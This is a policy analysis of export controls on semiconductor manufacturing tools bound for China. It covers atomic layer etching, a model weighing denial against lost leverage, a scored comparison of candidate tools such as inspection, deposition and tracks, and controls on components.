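Industry sources told the Chinese outlet Ijiwei that TSMC's Nanjing fab had ordered AMEC etchers for 5 nm work, according to TrendForce. This report should be read with caution because Khan's 2021 list of advanced fabs puts TSMC's most advanced node in China at 16 nm. The order may be for a type of machine qualified at 5 nm, not for making 5 nm chips in Nanjing.

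Independent evidence is more limited. In CSET's data, AMEC and Naura each had about 5% of the 2024 world market for dry etching tools. CSET warns against using market share to judge whether a company has a specific capability, and there is no separate figure for ALE. The US government found in 2015 that Chinese etchers were comparable to American ones, but that finding concerned 65 nm features. Naura's machines were suited to 55 nm and 28 nm chips in 2024, according to Noon, while AMEC had some tools for 5 nm.

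The best public evidence that China has mastered ALE would be that a fab had approved a Chinese etcher for self-aligned contacts on a 7 nm line. A researcher with access to the machine could also check whether each step stops by itself. Until someone publishes such evidence, officials shouldn't assume either that ALE is still a chokepoint or that China has mastered it.

### If China can make its own

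Opponents reply that uncertainty is a reason not to act, because controlling a product the buyer can get elsewhere mainly harms the seller. Semiliterate's *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China* collects evidence for this view. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that controls on chipmaking tools for China were ineffective because other countries weren't applying them. Lam Research later gave the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of Lam's competitors for every type of product.

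But the old system barely restricted exports. In 2018, American exporters filed only seven licence applications for chipmaking tools bound for China, and officials approved them all. Its failure shows that loose, unilateral rules are weak, but not that strict rules would be if Japan also applied them. Semiliterate itself supports controls on selected advanced tools and selected companies, coordinated with allies, to keep China about two generations behind.

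The other common objection is that controls give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. Noon replied in 2024 that this concern was moot, because China was already trying to replace foreign tools as fast as it could. He overstated the point, because Beijing's support alone had not persuaded fabs to buy Chinese machines. AMEC increased its research spending by 94% in 2024, to 2.45 billion yuan, but one company's spending isn't enough to tell how much export controls contributed to China's effort to replace foreign tools.

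Noon also proposed that the United States act on the toolmakers directly by denying them American technology, stopping Americans from working with them and blocking American investment in them. Wider controls on ALE tools would then be less likely to speed up the development of replacements for those tools. But companies cut off from American parts have more reason to develop or buy alternatives.

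### Ordinary etchers, installed machines and older chips

The strongest technical objection is that ordinary etchers can run ALE. Khan acknowledged in another endnote that if a rule covered every etcher with ALE built in, American companies could lose sales of ordinary etchers to AMEC. He hoped that controls would prompt toolmakers to sell separate machines for the two processes, but both processes benefit from the same valves and power supplies.

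The cost to suppliers depends heavily on how wide the rule is. Khan, Mann and Peterson put the ALE market at hundreds of millions of dollars. If it is $500 million and China buys 37% of it, the same as China's share of the overall tool market, foreign suppliers would lose at most $185 million in sales a year. At the 45% gross margin in Khan's calculations, that is about $83 million in gross profit.

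A ban on all dry etching tools would cost far more. China's share of the $18.5 billion market would be about $6.8 billion, of which Chinese companies supply roughly $2 billion. Foreign suppliers would therefore lose up to about $4.8 billion in sales and $2.2 billion in gross margin a year, though the actual loss would be smaller because existing rules already block some of these sales. Shilov's *Applied Materials preps for 'Angstrom Era' in chipmaking* reports that Applied Materials couldn't offer its newest tools to Chinese chipmakers and expected export restrictions to reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million.

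Khan suggested that governments compensate toolmakers with research funding equal to their lost gross margin. For a 16 nm threshold, he estimated the loss at $920 million over two years, after which fabs in other countries would replace the Chinese orders. He based this on projected spending of $13.2 billion in China in 2021. Yole later put that year's market at $30.0 billion. The two figures may cover different purchases, but the compensation could be much larger than he expected.

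Suppliers may also respond by moving production out of the United States. CSET warned in a later brief that conventional American controls typically don't stop companies from shipping tools made abroad, and that the foreign direct product rule encourages manufacturers to replace American technology over time. Half of Applied's manufacturing was already in Singapore. Companies had other reasons to build there, such as being close to customers, so the controls explain only part of this shift. Coordinated rules reduce the incentive to move, which is another reason to act with Japan.

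China also already has many foreign etchers, which would keep running under a ban on new machines. A wider control could therefore have only a limited effect on existing 7 nm lines. It would affect future lines more, especially if gate-all-around transistors need machines that China hasn't bought. Supporters can propose restricting servicing too. Khan pointed out that these restrictions would also need to cover technical data, or companies from other countries could offer the repairs. However, a servicing ban would give Chinese suppliers a market for parts as well as for new machines.

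Officials can most easily avoid disrupting the supply of older chips by licensing tools fab by fab. In Khan's figures, fabs at 16 nm and below accounted for only about 8% of projected Chinese spending on fab tools in 2021. A countrywide ban would therefore mostly have affected chips above 16 nm, including those for cars and household goods, and buyers outside China would also have faced shortages. A rule aimed at advanced fabs avoids most of that harm, but it avoids less when one company runs old and advanced lines at the same site and officials treat the whole site as advanced.

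### Denial now or leverage later

Even a control that works may reduce a government's leverage over China in the long term. While Chinese fabs depend on foreign tools, foreign governments can threaten to cut them off. A government that imposes a control carries out that threat, and may lose its leverage sooner if the control leads Chinese toolmakers to catch up faster.

In this hypothetical example, without a control, Chinese fabs buy foreign ALE tools until Chinese toolmakers match them in year 8. With a control, Chinese toolmakers get extra orders and funding, and match the foreign tools in year 5. The control denies China good ALE tools for five years, but it also ends foreign governments' leverage three years earlier.

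net benefit = (value of a year of denial × years of denial) − (value of a year of leverage × years of leverage lost)

The value of a year of denial excludes any value in simply being able to deny the tools. If a year of each is worth one unit, the control is worth 5 − 3 = +2 units. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Denial | Leverage lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | +2 |
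| Chinese tools arrive in year 3 under the control | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Ordinary etchers replace half of what ALE would have added | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Fabs stockpile two years' worth of tools | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A year of leverage is worth twice a year of denial | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Governments have only a 40% chance of using the leverage | 5 | 1.2 | +3.8 |
| Chinese tools would arrive in year 6 without a control | 5 | 1 | +4 |
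| The control slows Chinese toolmakers until year 9 | 9 | 0 | +9 |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the control is worthwhile only if Chinese tools arrive after year 4. It must also achieve more than 60% of the intended denial, the equivalent of three years out of five. An ALE control would find it hard to meet that test, because fabs seem to prefer ALE more often than they strictly need it. A control limited to tools with no good substitute would be more likely to pass.

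Several assumptions can fail together. If ordinary etchers replace half the benefit and fabs also stockpile for two years, the control achieves only 1.5 years' worth of denial and still gives up three years of leverage, for a net result of −1.5.

The value of leverage is the hardest to estimate. Cutting off new machines works slowly because fabs keep the ones they have, and a government that fears retaliation may never do it. Both are reasons to act early. But the threat can be useful even if nobody carries it out, for instance in negotiations over how China uses advanced chips.

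Timing also affects the result. Suppose governments wait until year 4, when Chinese toolmakers have finished half of an eight-year effort. The control then speeds up the remaining work to the five-year pace, so the tools arrive 2.5 years later, in year 6.5, instead of year 8. The control denies China the tools for 2.5 years but loses 1.5 years of leverage, for a net benefit of +1, which is worse than acting at once.

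But if every year after year 4 counts double because AI has become more important, acting at once gives 6 units of denial and loses 6 units of leverage, for a net benefit of zero. Waiting gives 5 and loses 3, for a net benefit of 2. This assumes that Chinese fabs don't expect the control. If they do, they can spend the four years stockpiling, and their suppliers may already be working at the faster pace, as YMTC's were in 2019.

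## Comparing the other tools and components that might be controlled

Officials need a way to compare ALE tools with other candidates for control, because each new restriction costs suppliers sales and allies will agree to only a limited number. American lawmakers have mostly asked whether China can make the item itself. In a letter reported by Business Standard, the chairmen of two House committees called for countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, similarly covered any machine or component that China doesn't make in high volume and to a standard comparable with the world market leader's.

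A machine can pass that test even if advanced fabs could manage without it or already own plenty. An amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would require officials to identify "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days and again every year for five years, so they would need a fuller, repeatable test.

### Six criteria and a score

The table lists six criteria, each scored from 0 to 5, where a high score favours a control. It describes scores of 0, 3 and 5, and scores of 1, 2 and 4 fall between those descriptions.

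| Criterion | Score of 5 | Score of 3 | Near zero (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need at advanced nodes | No acceptable yield without it | Better results, but fabs have an alternative | Little difference |
| Specificity to those nodes | Only advanced fabs buy it | Older fabs make about half of purchases | Almost every fab buys it |
| Supplying countries | One | Three | A country outside the agreement sells an equivalent |
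| Chinese substitutes | None on sale | 5–15% of China's purchases | Over half of China's purchases |
| Stock already in China | None | About half of what planned fabs need | More than planned fabs need |
| Ease of detecting a breach | The machine can't run without the supplier's staff | An inspector can identify it by model and serial number | It looks the same as a permitted item |

The overall score is the six numbers multiplied together, with the sixth root taken to bring the result back to the same scale:

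score = (need × specificity × countries × substitutes × stock × detection)^(1/6)

Multiplying the scores suits the problem better than adding them because most of the criteria describe something a control needs in order to work. A ban on an indispensable machine achieves little if fabs already own all they need. Suppose one candidate scores 5 on everything except stock, where it scores 0.5, and another scores 4 on everything. The first has the higher total, 25.5 against 24, but the lower overall score, 3.4 against 4.0. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero.

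EUV scanners would score close to 5 on every criterion. Only the Netherlands makes them, China has none in production, and each one fills three Boeing 747s, according to McGuire. Immersion scanners would score poorly on existing stock because China already has many. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates Chinese chipmakers have imported 343 since 2012, excluding those in foreign-owned fabs. Nobody outside China knows how many still work, but by the earlier calculation, about 116 could handle all the advanced wafers SMIC is expected to make in 2027.

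When a tool scores near zero, a different kind of control can sometimes work. If the score is low because buyers already have a large stock of the tool, officials can restrict servicing and spare parts. If it is low because makers of older chips also use the tool, a full ban would still work but would hurt them, so officials can instead block sales only to advanced fabs. A supplier that doesn't join the controls is harder to work around.

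### The candidates

For most of these machines, the next step would be to extend two existing entries on the US list. The December 2024 rule covered 24 types of tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), and created entry 3B993 for machines that serve both old and advanced nodes. Entry 3B994 covers further implanters and measuring tools. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that these entries restricted sales to only certain Chinese fabs, and recommended applying them to all of China.

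Atomic layer deposition, the counterpart of ALE, adds material in self-limiting cycles, so the film grows evenly even inside deep holes. Selective deposition grows a film on one material but not on the material next to it, which can save the fab a lithography step. The Dutch company ASM International, Tokyo Electron and several American companies make these machines. For the closest category in his table of chokepoints, advanced chemical vapour deposition, Khan also lists South Korea as a necessary partner. The US list already has many paragraphs on deposition. In the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, 3B993 adds machines for coating holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide with a film suited to memory cells. A countrywide control on these machines could slow CXMT's progress in DRAM, and memory now limits Huawei's output.

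An epitaxy machine grows a film whose atoms continue the crystal pattern of the silicon beneath. Fabs use it to build the stack of silicon and silicon-germanium sheets for gate-all-around transistors. Applied Materials and ASM International are the leading suppliers, and there are smaller ones in Japan. The 2023 rule covers low-temperature machines for this work. A wider control would cover reactors that are also used to make power chips. A note in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories*, a distributor's undated copy of entry 3B001, uses "ALE" to mean atomic layer epitaxy, so searching the list for that abbreviation can return epitaxy rather than etching.

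Ion implanters come from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The description in 3B994 is very broad, covering machines for 300 mm wafers with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts, a range that many ordinary implanters share. The entry works only because it applies to certain buyers. If it applied to all of China, it would stop sales to almost every new 300 mm fab there, including those that make chips for cars.

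A fab needs inspection and measurement tools to raise its yield, although they don't shape the chip. If a faulty machine starts scratching wafers, inspection may reveal it within days, whereas the fab may not otherwise find out until finished chips fail, up to three months later. KLA leads the market, and Japanese companies are strong in electron microscopes and mask inspection. Khan thought an agreement between the United States and Japan might be enough to control some advanced types, with five other countries as optional partners. Entry 3B993 covers many tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller. Entry 3B994 adds film-measuring tools with software for non-planar transistors, such as fin and gate-all-around designs. A supplier might avoid that paragraph of the entry by removing the software. Chinese toolmakers still trail in some inspection systems, though they have narrowed the gap in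 etching, deposition and cleaning, according to The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*.

A track coats the wafer with photoresist before exposure and develops it afterwards. Khan lists Japan as the only country whose participation is needed to control tracks for EUV and immersion scanners. The 2023 rule covers tracks for EUV, so a wider control would add those for immersion. China has its own supplier, Kingsemi, which the MATCH Act names as a company of concern. The larger problem is that China probably has about as many tracks as immersion scanners, because each scanner normally runs connected to a track.

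Mask-writing machines draw the circuit on the mask, usually with an electron beam. Companies in Japan, the United States, Germany and Austria make them, and Austria's IMS Nanofabrication builds some of the fastest models. Companies in Sweden and Germany make the laser versions. One mask can print thousands of wafers, so a handful of machines can serve several fabs, and even a small stock lasts a long time. Khan's table shows that controls already covered both kinds in 2021. Another of his reasons for keeping the controls was that an electron beam can also draw directly on a wafer, which is far too slow for phone chips but may be fast enough for a small batch of military ones.

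Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make cryogenic etchers. Entry 3B993 covers deep etching of insulating materials in two paragraphs. One repeats the 2023 criteria, including pulsed power and fast valves, while the other drops those hardware conditions but applies only to holes less than 40 nm wide at the top. A countrywide ban would mainly affect flash memory with the most layers. Flash doesn't limit Chinese AI chips, and Chinese machines for etching deep holes are reportedly already in use. The original MATCH Act also named tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the layers of an HBM stack. If the aim is to limit AI chips, those tools might be a higher priority than cryogenic etchers.

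For ALE, 3B993 partly closes a gap in 3B001.c. It covers directional etchers with pulsed power, valves that switch in under 500 milliseconds and a chuck with at least 10 separately controlled heating elements. The 16-element etcher in the earlier example would therefore need a licence to go to one of the restricted fabs. But Chinese competition in ordinary etching is growing. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing AMEC's etchers for their fabs in China, according to The Standard's sources, though Samsung denies it.

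The table scores a countrywide ban on new machines of each kind. The scores are judgements based on this evidence. The scores for stock are the least certain because nobody has published a count for anything except scanners.

| Candidate | Need | Specificity | Countries | Substitutes | Stock | Detection | Total | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and measurement | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 3.4 |
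| Atomic layer and selective deposition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Mask writers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Cryogenic etchers | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 3.1 |
| Epitaxy | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 3.1 |
| Immersion tracks | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 20.5 | 2.8 |
| Ion implanters | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| ALE tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 2.0 |

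Tracks have the second-highest total but rank sixth overall because China already has many of them. The candidates ranked second to fifth are too close to separate. For example, if China had more deposition tools than assumed, and deposition's stock score fell from 3 to 2, deposition would drop from second to fifth. Several people should therefore score the candidates independently, and officials should look at the range of results.

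ALE comes last mainly because a breach would be hard to detect. If inspectors could identify an ALE tool as easily as a deposition tool, its score would rise to 2.7. Thermal ALE is closer to this case because it uses distinctive equipment. Controlling all advanced plasma etchers would also solve the detection problem, but the control would be less specific, and China has a large stock of these tools. That option scores 5, 2, 4, 2, 1 and 3, for an overall score of only 2.5.

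### Different weights and missing allies

Officials may care about some criteria more than others. They can triple a criterion's weight by including its score three times in the product and taking the eighth root, or leave a criterion out by taking the fifth root of the product of the other five scores.

In the last two columns of the next table, the weights are the same but one ally refuses to join. A candidate's score for supplying countries drops to 0.5 if the missing ally sells an equivalent machine, and to zero if it is the only supplier. Inspection tools lose only one point without the Netherlands, because Khan treats Dutch participation as optional.

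| Candidate | Specificity tripled | Detection tripled | Stock left out | Netherlands stays out | Japan stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and measurement | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Atomic layer and selective deposition | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mask writers | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Cryogenic etchers | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Epitaxy | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
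| Immersion tracks | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Ion implanters | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| ALE tools | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

An official who worries most about shortages of older chips would triple the weight on specificity, which raises cryogenic etchers to about the same level as inspection tools. If a servicing ban would gradually disable the machines China already has, it makes sense to leave out the stock criterion. Tracks then move from sixth place to first, so officials should decide on servicing before they decide which machines to add. ALE tools rank seventh or lower in every case.

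The Netherlands staying out would mostly affect deposition and epitaxy. If Japan stays out, no candidate scores above 2.5, and a control on tracks becomes pointless. Sales figures suggest that Dutch and Japanese companies have already replaced some American tools in China. McGuire cites the House investigation's finding that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American companies couldn't supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. Some of the growth may have been stockpiling, but it's hard to explain the gap by stockpiling alone.

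### Controlling the parts instead

Noon also proposed restricting what Chinese toolmakers buy. This would make it harder for them to fill the extra orders that tool controls bring them.

McGuire argues that the current rules on parts fail because the United States restricts more than its allies do. It has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American parts, while allied governments restrict only parts specially designed for tools that they control countrywide. The United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of these parts, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors. A Chinese company that loses its American power supply may be able to fit a Japanese one. McGuire would extend the foreign direct product rule for specially marked organisations to every Chinese toolmaker. He would also suspend the exemption for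 33 allied countries and restore it for each country that adopted equivalent controls.

Ball (2025), who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a similar case at the same hearing in *Export Control Loopholes*. Ball said China could still buy some parts of EUV scanners from American and allied companies.

The usual objection is that parts are generic and easy to reroute. That is truer of some than of others.

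| Component | What it does | Other buyers | Version most worth controlling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | Switch gases in and out of the chamber | Drug, chemical and display plants | Very fast valves that last for millions of cycles |
| Power supplies | Create the plasma and set the ion energy | Makers of solar cells, displays and coated glass | Pulsed supplies that hold ion energy within a few volts |
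| Vacuum pumps | Remove gas and waste | Laboratories and many factories | Pumps built for corrosive gases, though these have other uses too |
| Electrostatic chucks | Hold the wafer and even out its temperature | Few outside chipmaking | Chucks with many separate heating elements |
| Optics | Focus light in scanners and inspection tools | Makers of lasers, cameras and telescopes | Lenses for 193 nm light and mirrors for EUV |

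If Chinese toolmakers built 2,000 process chambers a year, each with ten half-kilogram fast valves, a year's supply of valves would weigh 10 tonnes and fit in one lorry. A distributor in a third country could order the valves for a display factory, and customs officers would have little reason to stop them. Small parts are also cheap to stockpile.

A control doesn't have to stop every part, however, because a machine can't be finished if any part is missing. If smugglers can supply 80% of the valves that toolmakers need, 70% of the power supplies and 40% of the chucks, the toolmakers can finish only 40% of their machines. Stopping more valves would make no difference until the valve supply fell below 40%. Officials should therefore concentrate on the one or two parts that are hardest to reroute or replace. Chucks and scanner optics look like the best candidates, since the versions used in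 chipmaking have few other buyers. Controls on pumps would cause the most trouble for other industries.

Interchangeable parts also create a risk for the United States. If a toolmaker can replace an American power supply with a Japanese one, it may eventually be able to use a Chinese one. CSET warned that allied toolmakers could drop American parts too.

There is little public evidence on how much Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts. McGuire says they are "extremely reliant" on American and allied components but gives no figures for any type of part. He also estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips. His source is a news article about Chinese lithography machines, so the estimate is weak evidence about the valves or chucks in a Chinese etcher. He and Ball both worked on these policies in government and may know more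 than they can publish.

If American parts were irreplaceable, the listing of most Chinese toolmakers should have made it hard for them to deliver machines. Instead, nine of ten publicly traded toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026. If they did so by switching to Japanese and European parts, a controlled part would still be a chokepoint. If they used up stockpiles of American parts, it might still be one. If they found Chinese replacements, it would be too late for controls. Researchers could find out which happened by disassembling Chinese etchers built before and after December 2024 and recording where each part came from.
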